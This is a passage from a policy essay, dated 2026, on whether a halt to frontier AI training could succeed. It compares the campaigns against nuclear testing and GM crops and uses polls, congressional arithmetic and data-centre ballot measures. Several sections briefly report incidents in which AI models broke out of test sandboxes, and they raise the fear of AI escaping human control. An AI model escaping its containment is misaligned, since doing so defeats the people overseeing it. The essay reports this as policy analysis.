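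A headline does not establish what caused the outages. A software fault can bring down a bank's systems, and so can criminals, with or without help from an existing AI model. The outages would be a larger version of the July break-in only if an AI system had acted on its own. If criminals had used an existing model, stopping the training of new ones would not have prevented the outages, although campaigners could say that it would prevent something worse.

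Until investigators publish a finding, the outages are at most a possible trigger event, though the GM case suggests the public may not wait for the finding.

### Blaming the fence

A reader of the Hugging Face story can conclude either that the test environment was badly sealed or that the model was too dangerous to build. OpenAI acted on the first conclusion and paused its testing while it improved its sandboxing, the isolation of code in a controlled environment.

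Much of the public may not see the 2026 incidents as harm from frontier AI training. The ability to break in came from training, and more capable models will be harder to contain. But a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented the break-in, so better sandboxing is a sensible response. If people blame the sandbox, they will ask for a stronger one, which companies can build without training any less.

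The nuclear campaigners faced the same problem. After Bravo, the Americans closed a far larger area of the Pacific during tests. This protected fishing crews, but no closure could keep strontium-90 out of milk on another continent. Fallout showed that careful testing was not enough, at least until the tests went underground.

AI has had an accident like the Lucky Dragon's, but not yet a harm like strontium-90, one that spreads however careful the companies are. Besides fixing the sandbox, Altman said the industry might have to pace its development to give society time to adapt. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition that July asking the US government to support international work on ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI development. For now, many of the people doing the training are among those who blame it for the danger.

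### Lost jobs and nearby data centres

Many more people expect AI to take jobs than can point to a job it has taken. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs. In October, 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was describing the future when he said he could "just see" a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

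Large-scale job losses would easily pass the second and third tests, but they would be hard to attribute to AI. An employer who cuts staff may blame AI, weak sales or interest rates, and may not know how much each contributed. Economists can compare employment in jobs that AI can do with employment in others, but a dismissed worker knows only their own case. Much of the damage could also fall on people who are never hired and aren't told why.

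In a January 2026 Fox News poll reported in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 53% of registered voters said AI had made little difference to their lives, 26% said it had helped them and 20% said it had harmed them. The October poll that ABC News reported shows the same gap between people's views of AI's effect on society and on themselves, with 57% calling it bad for society but 49% calling it bad for them personally and 50% good. GM food had no comparable group of satisfied users in 1999.

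Data centres are the part of the AI industry that people can see. Neighbours can hear the noise and read their electricity bills for as long as the building operates. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, opponents of data centres gave their reasons in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

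Krueger argues that voters in the November elections, which went badly for the data-centre industry, wanted a pause on AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some support, reporting that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data centre in their community. But when people explained their views in their own words, they mentioned water, noise and bills far more often than the technology. Data centres pass all three tests for the people who live near them, but mainly as a reason to stop building them.

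### What Americans told pollsters about a pause

In autumn 2026 several organisations polled Americans on slowing or pausing AI, and each asked a different question. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Two firms surveyed 1,000 registered voters for CNBC (UA.News, *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*). Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, asked about Sanders and Casar's proposed bill (Common Dreams). In September, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only about the speed of AI development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

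| Poll, 2026 | Choice offered, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause development of more advanced AI models, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CNBC, 14–18 October | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |
| Data for Progress, September | Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar pause and superintelligence ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
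| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In every poll that offered a pause, more respondents chose it than the alternative, even when the alternative mentioned China. The size of the lead is less reliable. Questions that describe one proposal and ask whether people support it usually draw more agreement than questions that present two sides, which probably explains part of the 20-point gap between the Data for Progress and Politico polls.

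In YouGov's poll for CBS News, taken on 16–18 September, most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). They wanted to slow it down. Some of the people who chose "pause" in the other polls would probably have chosen the weaker "slow down" if pollsters had offered it.

Krueger cites the Politico poll and a September poll for the Wall Street Journal as evidence that Americans "of all political stripes" favour a pause. Politico's figures by 2024 vote support him only narrowly on the right, where 44% wanted to pause and 40% to continue. On the left, 58% wanted to pause and 28% to continue. CNBC's figures contradict his claim for supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, of whom 55% preferred to continue while Congress prepares rules and only 27% wanted a pause.

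Public support for slowing AI down also predates the 2026 incidents. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, published by Axios in *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, though the think tank that commissioned the poll favours a cautious approach. In January 2026, six in ten voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too fast. That is close to the 64% AP-NORC found in September, after the break-ins, though the two questions weren't identical. The July 2026 incidents therefore don't seem to have created this majority.

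### Support is not priority

Lakshya Jain analyses polls for the magazine The Argument. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not put AI in their top two.

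People who give such an answer may not believe it firmly enough to act on it. The results also depend heavily on the wording. The widely reported Politico figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes 26% who saw only a moderate risk. When the October poll for ABC News asked about a high risk of extinction, 33% agreed.

Jain's survey came before the July break-ins, so AI's rank may have risen since. Evidence from later in the year is indirect because it concerns data centres. In early September, a New York Times and Siena University poll found 61% of likely voters opposed to building them, but most cared more about economic and foreign policy, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). The economy and the cost of living were the top issues in most polls before the midterms,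 according to The National's *Will Trump's data centre reckoning boost Democrats in the midterms?* (2026). In the CBS exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue.

Far fewer than the 52% who support a pause will therefore choose a candidate based on it. A politician risks very little by ignoring a majority if few of its members vote on the issue.

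A low rank does not prove that people don't care, however. In 2023 fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, and fewer than 0.5% named Medicare or Social Security. Politicians don't take this to mean that voters would accept losing their pensions. People asked for the top issue name what is pressing that week, and they may not mention a settled concern until somebody threatens it. Asking people what they would pay or give up for a pause would better measure how much they care.

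The GM campaign suggests that a halt doesn't need a mass movement. Its protests in the late 1990s were small, and some relied on stunts, as when activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices. Broad unease and a few determined people were apparently enough where governments were willing to listen.

Feelings about AI also seem to be getting stronger. The share of Americans who say they are angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Angry people are more likely than worried people to attend a meeting.

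### If the decisive harm comes too late

Many supporters of a halt most fear an irreversible harm, such as an AI permanently escaping human control. On this view, the public would see the harm only when it was too late for a halt to help. Smaller incidents might not build support for a halt, because each time engineers fix one, the public learns that such problems can be fixed.

The precedents suggest that a smaller or merely suspected harm can move people to act before the harm they fear most arrives. People feared nuclear war most, and it never came, but the campaign against nuclear testing grew out of concern about the lesser harm of fallout. The campaign against GM crops succeeded without any proven harm.

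But the halt then tends to address the substitute harm, as the 1963 treaty addressed fallout. Anger about electricity bills could produce limits on data centres, alarm about break-ins could produce security rules, and lost jobs might produce a tax or a retraining scheme. Companies could keep training frontier models under all of these, at least for a time.

The other difficulty is time. About four years and eight months passed between Castle Bravo and the start of the test suspension, and a little over three years between the BSE announcement and the ministers' declaration on GM crops. The same intervals, counted from the Hugging Face break-in, would end in late 2029 and early 2031. Two cases can't give a reliable schedule, and news travels faster now. Still, anyone who expects the decisive harm before 2029 needs this campaign to move faster than either of the others did.

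### Grade: partly present

As of December 2026, AI partly meets this condition. People can see the harm from data centres near their homes, trace it to a building and expect it to last, which is enough for a moratorium on construction. The evidence for a halt to training is weaker. AI models clearly carried out the break-ins of 2026, but these hardly affected ordinary people, and the obvious remedy was better containment. Job losses are mostly a fear about the future, and only one voter in five reported personal harm in January.

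Perceived harm could be enough, as it was with GM food, and people already see plenty of harm from AI. But they don't blame the training of new models for anything they are exposed to in everyday life. An official finding that an AI system had caused the November outages by itself would come closest to changing that, and would be a reason to raise the grade.

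## Condition two: an office-holder able and willing to block

A halt meets this condition if some person or public body can stop the activity by refusing something, and if campaigners can get them to refuse. A minister who agrees with the campaigners is little use to them without any say in the matter.

An office-holder needs less determination to block an activity that cannot go ahead without official approval. Officials could stop a GM crop by leaving its application undecided, and American nuclear tests needed the president's consent. But a company that wants to train a bigger AI model in the United States needs no licence, so someone would have to intervene to stop it.

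### Five governments with 30 votes

In 1999 ministers from the EU's 15 member states voted on European Commission proposals in the Council. Larger countries had more votes, from 10 each for Germany, France, Italy and Britain down to 2 for Luxembourg. A proposal needed a qualified majority of 62 of the 87 votes to pass, so countries with at least 26 votes between them could form a blocking minority.

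At the environment ministers' meeting of 24 and 25 June, five governments declared that they would have new authorisations suspended until the Commission proposed rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30, four more than a blocking minority required. The group could have lost Denmark or Luxembourg, but not both. Losing Greece would have left it with 25 votes, one too few.

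Seven more governments, including Germany's and Spain's, signed a milder declaration that promised a precautionary approach. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

### The Commission could have overruled them

Thirty votes were enough to stop the ministers from approving a crop, but under the 1990 directive the EU still approved it if the ministers deadlocked.

When a country objected to a crop, the Commission's draft decision went first to a committee of national officials. If the committee could not reach a qualified majority, the draft went to the ministers, who had three months to act. They could adopt it by qualified majority, but all 15 had to agree to reject or change it. If they did not act in that time, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own draft.

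The Commission had already used this rule. In June 1996 the ministers considered an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, and France, which had sponsored the application, was almost alone in supporting it. The Commission still approved the maize in January 1997, after consulting its scientific committees.

After June 1999 the Commission could have done the same with the queued applications, and it didn't. Its members were caretakers that summer, but the new Commission that took office in September also held back. One reason is probably that approving the maize had achieved so little. Austria and Luxembourg banned the crop within weeks, under a clause that let member states provisionally restrict an approved product if they had grounds to think it risky. France went further with two kinds of GM oilseed rape that the Commission approved in 1997. The directive left the final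 consent to the country that had handled the application, and France never gave it.

After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, its panel found in 2006 that the EU had operated a general moratorium, and pointed to both the five governments and the Commission's failure to move applications forward. The way the moratorium ended supports this reading. In April 2004 ministers deadlocked over the sweetcorn, and the next month the Commission approved it under the same kind of rule it had declined to use since 1999. The Commission had become willing to act, though no government had lost any votes that mattered.

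Campaigners could reach some of the ministers because Green parties had entered government. Dominique Voynet in France and Edo Ronchi in Italy were Green environment ministers, and Jürgen Trittin, a German Green, chaired the June meeting because Germany held the Council's rotating presidency. Having a Green minister did not guarantee that a government would oppose GM crops. Trittin's government signed only the milder declaration, and Voynet's had allowed farmers to grow the Ciba-Geigy maize in late 1997. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg joined the blocking group without Green environment ministers. The campaign could lobby several governments and needed only enough of them to reach 26 votes.

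### Eisenhower's choice

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission could work on weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to give at least once a year. Eisenhower approved each series of tests, and he could stop them without a vote in Congress or the Pentagon's agreement.

Until late 1957 most of Eisenhower's technical advice came from people who wanted to keep testing. In June that year Strauss brought three weapons scientists to the White House, including Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller. They told Eisenhower that a few more years of tests would produce "clean" bombs with very little fallout. He had no scientists of his own to check the claim, and he passed it on to reporters that week.

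In October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Eisenhower responded by making Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his first full-time science adviser and moving an advisory committee of scientists into the White House. The committee ended the Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly on advising him about what the United States would lose by halting tests. After the committee backed a suspension in April 1958, Eisenhower told Killian that Teller and his colleagues had never completely convinced him.

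Detection was the remaining problem. In July and August scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations, with help from ships and aircraft, could detect most explosions above five kilotons. They finished on 21 August, and the next day Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for one year from the start of talks, renewable a year at a time. Strauss had left the Atomic Energy Commission at the end of June, but his successor, John McCone, also wanted to go on testing, and so did Quarles at the Pentagon. They got one last series of tests in Nevada that autumn but could not block the suspension.

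Because the suspension depended on one man's decision, it was also easy to undo. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. He never resumed it, but Kennedy did, within days of the Soviet explosion in 1961. The 1963 treaty was harder to get and to drop because it needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19.

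Voters had little direct influence over Eisenhower, who could not run for a third term. Foreign opinion reached him through his secretary of state, and he heeded it only after rejecting a test halt for three years.

### What Trump could do, and what he has said

Eisenhower was stopping his own government's tests, whereas private companies train AI models, and no statute plainly lets a president order them to stop. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised it. A president could still restrict chip exports, withdraw government contracts or invoke emergency powers. The companies could sue, but they might not, since several of their heads say they want to slow down. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went only as far as making companies report their largest training runs, and Trump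 revoked it on his first day back in office.

The larger obstacle is that Trump doesn't want a halt. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax, and said that people who wanted a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies treat company heads' warnings as overblown or self-serving.

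Three days later he signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to let internal and external auditors assess the safety of their work, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary and leaves room for regulation later, but Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", and audits do not halt training. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. European officials were able to stop GM crops through inaction because the crops needed this kind of permission.

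On 19 November he repeated the refusal to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, telling them that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing.

Sanders thinks Trump may still be open to persuasion. "He is not stupid," he told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, adding that Trump is a good politician who changes his mind every day. Eisenhower's example gives this some support, since he refused from 1955 to 1957 and then reversed himself in August 1958. But the two influences that moved Eisenhower are weaker now. Trump has shown little concern that allies might drift away over AI, and the joint call for oversight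 from Singapore, the EU and others in September did not soften his remarks in Shenzhen. Nobody in his cabinet has publicly played the role that Dulles played in private, though minutes of any private argument may stay secret for decades, as Dulles's did.

### Congress after the midterms

Congress could create the power that the president lacks. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats in November 2026 and will hold the chamber by 56 to 44 from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). That is their biggest midterm gain since 1958, when the election came ten weeks after Eisenhower announced the test suspension. In the House, they had gained 42 seats by mid-November. They held 212 before the election, according to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026), so they should have about 254 of the 435.

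A bill can pass the House with a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it again.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats from January 2027 | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
|---|---|---|---|
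| Pass the House | 218 | about 254 | none |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | about 254 | about 36 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could plausibly win over four Republican senators, since some Republicans have already joined them in proposals to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press. Senate Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by simple majority. The veto is a much bigger obstacle. On election night Trump promised to veto anything Democrats passed, according to Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress*. HeadTopics' *Democratic sweep of competitive Senate elections caps off national rebuke of GOP* quotes Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, as saying Trump would veto popular bills "at his own peril". Schumer plans to pass such bills and dare Trump to veto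 them, but he was speaking about lowering the cost of living and hasn't made a pause on AI one of those bills.

Democrats do not agree on a halt to training, although the table also assumes that they do. Schumer's stated priority on AI is protecting households from the electricity costs of data centres. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wants independent tests of leading models and clearer liability for the harm they do. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports all three positions, and companies could comply with any of them while training larger models every year.

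### The Sanders–Casar bill as written

Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer of the bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Oversight Committee, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Sanders intends to reintroduce it, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

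The House text defines "advanced" models, which the sponsors' earlier summaries did not. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (additions or multiplications), and the head of the new department would adjust that figure every year, The Standard reports. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice as many in 2022, so the threshold would cover every recent frontier model. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. OpenAI could not improve the model behind ChatGPT and, on a literal reading, could not retrain it to remove a fault.

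Besides prison, individuals could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

Under the bill, any delay in setting up the new department would prolong the halt, as delay did with GM crops, whereas delay now allows training to continue. The president would still have much influence, because he nominates the heads of departments. A president who disliked the pause could try to fill the department quickly with people who would write light rules, and the Senate could resist mainly by rejecting his nominees.

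### Ways round a veto

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told AsiaOne that Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the bills Congress must pass each year to keep the government running. He said the probability of legislation "is much higher than people anticipate".

Congress has imposed a moratorium this way before. In 1992 senators attached a nine-month halt on American underground nuclear tests to a spending bill for energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush objected to the halt, but the bill also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed it a month before an election. A president can accept a halt he dislikes if it comes attached to something he wants. The precedent is less encouraging for opponents of AI training because Congress could withhold the public money that paid for nuclear tests, whereas companies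 and investors pay for training. Congress would have to forbid a private activity, which a president would find easier to denounce.

In a second precedent, the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze won over much of the public and one chamber of Congress, but not the president. In May 1983, after one of the largest campaigns in American history, the House passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze. The Senate rejected a similar measure that autumn, and Ronald Reagan went on building missiles. In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, modelled on the freeze campaign and with a budget of more than a million dollars, Associated Press reports.

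From January, Democratic committee chairs will also be able to compel company heads to testify. Casar has said the testimony should be under oath. Lofgren and other senior Democrats have already asked five companies to report cases in which their AI did things its designers did not intend. Hearings can produce the official findings about harm that campaigners lack, though they do not stop training runs.

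### Towns and states

Local voters can block a data centre without federal action. On 3 November, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Rosebud Consulting counted 44 successful restrictions, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The one defeat among the 41 was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, money clearly didn't decide the results.

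Many of the measures are narrower than the headline number suggests. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists nine Ohio towns that voted for bans. Five, including Piqua and Granville, banned data centres outright, and the other four banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and National Law Review notes that existing sites may become more valuable as new ones get harder to build. A company that already owns a large training site could therefore gain an advantage over its rivals.

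The 25-megawatt threshold exempts ordinary data centres and covers the huge campuses that frontier training uses. But 40 towns make up a tiny part of the country, and a company that loses a vote in one can apply to another.

Governors can act on a larger scale. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction and unseated Greg Abbott. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, took up the call for a moratorium and won re-election, as Krueger points out. Neither result proves that the issue decided the race, and Republicans were losing almost everywhere that year. A moratorium would also matter far more in Texas, one of the industry's main building sites, than in New Hampshire, which has little of the industry to stop. In either state, a lasting statewide ban would normally need a vote of the legislature, but governors can slow permits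 through the officials they appoint. Oregon has already paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

### Can the companies just move?

Harrison argued in 2023 that American states, unlike European countries over GM crops, would not push each other towards stricter rules. If California restricted training, companies could move to Texas, as Oracle and Tesla had done for other reasons. Restrictions on frontier training would therefore have to come from the federal government.

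This is still mostly right about where training takes place. Training can run anywhere with chips and electricity, and Trump said after the election that he would work with states that "want to become RICH" from AI. But moving is harder than it was, because frontier training now needs enormous sites that can't be relocated and take years to connect to the grid. The refuge in Harrison's example has also just elected a governor who wants to stop construction. If several of the states with spare land and power did the same, companies would lose time, even though no single state could stop them.

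A state can also regulate what companies sell there. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states. California might similarly ban the sale of AI models trained above some limit, and a developer could not avoid the ban by moving its head office to Texas. No state has tried this, and courts might treat a model used in every state differently from pork.

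Congress could override such a law through pre-emption, the rule that federal law prevails over state law. Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, as McQue reports. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and lawmakers have not agreed on whether new federal rules should override state laws. A federal safety law could leave campaigners worse off if it required audits of frontier models but barred states from doing anything stricter.

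### The European Commission, 27 years on

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its global turnover. The strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill.

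None of this covers training abroad. A company can train a model in Texas, use it in its own offices and sell it to Americans, and the act does not apply until the company offers the model in Europe. The Commission could make a new model less profitable by keeping it out of a large market, but it could not prevent anyone from building it.

Governments also cannot repeat what they did in June 1999. The AI Act requires no approval before a company sells a model, so there is no application to hold up and no vote for a minority to block. If the Commission does nothing, the model stays on sale. The act also makes the Commission, not the member states, responsible for supervising these models. Harrison noted in 2023 that this was a loss for campaigners, who had used the GM system's many points of entry. National regulators keep some power under privacy law. Italy's data protection authority used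 it in March 2023, and OpenAI shut Italians out of ChatGPT for about four weeks. Many of them downloaded software that disguised their location.

### Are the campaigners' allies in the right offices?

In 2023 Harrison thought that the lack of political allies outweighed every reason for optimism about AI protests. Hardly any policymaker backed a pause, and some of those most worried about AI concluded instead that their own country must develop it first. Trump has made the same argument more bluntly in his remarks about China.

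The first half of that judgement is out of date. Sanders, Casar and several other members of Congress now want to stop frontier training by law. But they have less power than the GM campaigners' allies had in 1999, who ran ministries and voted on the applications. The AI campaign's allies in Congress can introduce bills and question witnesses, but to pass a law they need the agreement of colleagues who want milder rules and of a president who wants none. The campaign's strongest allies in office are in the places that decide whether data centres can be built.

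### Grade: partly present

The grade as of December 2026 differs for each of the four forms of halt.

**A halt by American law does not meet this condition.** Congress could order a halt, but its Republican leaders have declined to restrict AI, the Democrats who would succeed them are not asking for a pause, and Trump would probably veto it. Unless there is a crisis or he changes his mind, the first realistic opening comes when a new president takes office in January 2029.

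No office-holder is both able and willing to halt training through an international agreement. The governments that have asked for oversight do not control the companies doing the most advanced training. The American president could negotiate an agreement but opposes the idea. A formal treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, as the test ban did.

A joint slowdown by the companies partly meets this condition. The head of an AI company can stop its training by instructing staff, a more direct power than any politician has. Employees can sometimes influence these decisions. In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone footage, after about 3,000 of its staff signed a protest letter. But Hassabis and Amodei attach conditions to any pause, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to produce less, so even willing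 companies might need the government's permission to slow down together.

This condition is partly met for limits on data centres. Voters and officials in dozens of towns have used their power to refuse sites, and two governors have promised to try to do so statewide. No one with national authority is willing to do the same. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, is the more important of the two governors for frontier training.

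## Condition three: buyers who can refuse the product

Campaigners can also press a technology's buyers, provided enough of them can easily refuse it. It helps if a few large buyers stand between the makers and the public, because campaigners then have to persuade a handful of managers instead of millions of shoppers. The refusals must also reduce the whole industry's revenue, which they won't do if buyers switch to a rival that sells much the same thing.

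### How the supermarkets dropped GM ingredients

From 1996, shippers brought American soya to Europe with GM and conventional beans mixed together, and manufacturers used it in many processed foods. Shoppers could not tell which products contained GM soya, and supermarkets could tell only if suppliers kept the two crops apart from the farm onwards.

Friends of the Earth and other groups pressed the supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, acted first, promising in March 1998 that its own-label food would contain no GM ingredients from May. Farmers Weekly's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998) reports that many in the food industry claimed nobody could guarantee this for imported soya, but that Iceland had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who would keep GM and non-GM crops separate and submit to audits. The company's technical manager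 recalled in Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999) that government officials had said it would not find any such suppliers.

The larger chains held out for another year. Then Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's dropped GM ingredients from their own brands within a day of each other in March 1999. Sainsbury's also formed a consortium with retailers including Carrefour in France, Delhaize in Belgium and Migros in Switzerland to find non-GM supplies (Farmers Weekly, *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food*, 1999). At the end of April, Tesco, Britain's biggest supermarket chain, and Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer, also dropped GM ingredients.

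Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, follows Schurman and Munro in explaining how these decisions spread from shops to seed companies. Each business in the food chain depends on the next one to buy its goods, so when shops refuse a product, processors and grain handlers stop buying it and farmers stop buying the seed. Some farmers outside the EU also avoided GM crops because they feared European buyers would reject the harvest. After two decades of mergers, a few chains dominated European food retailing. They competed hard on quality, which made them easy to embarrass, and they were powerful enough to dictate to suppliers. In the United States, grain handlers and processors were more concentrated than retailers, and shoppers' complaints did not get as far up the chain.

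### Why refusing GM food was cheap

Only about 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize, according to The Independent. Conventional soya could replace GM soya in recipes. Seed companies could even profit from a switch to non-GM ingredients. Deutsche Bank (1999) pointed out to investors that DuPont, which sold GM seed, was also promoting a line of soya beans as non-GM.

Supermarkets were slower to act where refusal would have cost more. Several either had no plans to stop farmers feeding GM soya to the animals that supplied their meat or were still considering it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce*. Europe kept importing GM soya as animal feed throughout the moratorium.

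A minority of customers can get a product withdrawn when nobody minds losing it, and keeping GM ingredients brought the supermarkets no customers. Tesco's technical director said customers had told the company that GM products offered "no new benefits", and one in four of those it surveyed wanted them removed (Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999)). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* reports that, under questioning, these customers turned out to be a rather small percentage, though even fewer positively wanted GM food.

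Labels helped the minority to act. From September 1998 EU rules required them on most food that contained GM soya or maize, so manufacturers had to either remove the ingredient or disclose it. American rules required no label, so shoppers there could not easily identify GM ingredients and refuse them. Labels did not always deter buyers. In 1996 the British company Zeneca began selling GM tomato paste in clearly labelled cans, and it sold well. By 1999 the same label would have put shoppers off, and shops stopped stocking the paste.

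### What reached the seed companies

American maize exports to the EU fell by more than 90% in 1998, according to USDA's *Biotechnology* (2000), but most supermarkets did not act until 1999. The main cause was regulation rather than refusal by buyers. American farmers had planted GM varieties that the EU had not approved, and any bulk cargo might contain some. The Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* reports the industry's estimate of about $300 million a year in lost sales as a cost of the moratorium on approvals.

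The refusal by food companies is easier to trace in the financial markets. In May 1999 Deutsche Bank analyst Timothy Ramey published two reports advising investors to avoid companies that depended on GM crops, the second titled *GMOs Are Dead*. He thought the crops safe and useful, but added that one could say the same of nuclear power. In July the bank noted that bans by Nestlé and Unilever were helping to create a higher price for non-GM crops. By late August Monsanto's shares had fallen 11% in six months, and those of Delta & Pine Land, a seed company it was buying, had fallen 18%, while the stock market rose (edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*). Ramey was also pessimistic because he thought the world already had too much grain and better yields would push prices down further.

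Later that year investors in New York wanted Monsanto to sell off part of its business and blamed European protests for its weak prospects, according to IATP, an American farm policy institute. In December Monsanto agreed to merge with the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn.

Field trials of GM crops in the EU fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison attributes part of the fall to activists who destroyed trial crops, often in secret, to make further trials more expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. But a company also has little reason to test a crop that supermarkets will not stock and governments will not approve, and the totals don't separate the effects of sabotage, supermarket refusals and government decisions.

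Large American buyers were able to end the growing of a GM potato without crop destruction or government action. Monsanto's insect-resistant NewLeaf potato had official approval and was already being planted, but growers gave it up after restaurant chains and catering companies told them of their fears of campaigns about GM french fries. The buyers did not stop the technology, because American farmers went on planting GM maize and soya for animal feed and processed ingredients. Schurman and Munro conclude in *Targeting capital* that the British movement effectively closed the British market to GM products, while the American movement had a negligible impact.

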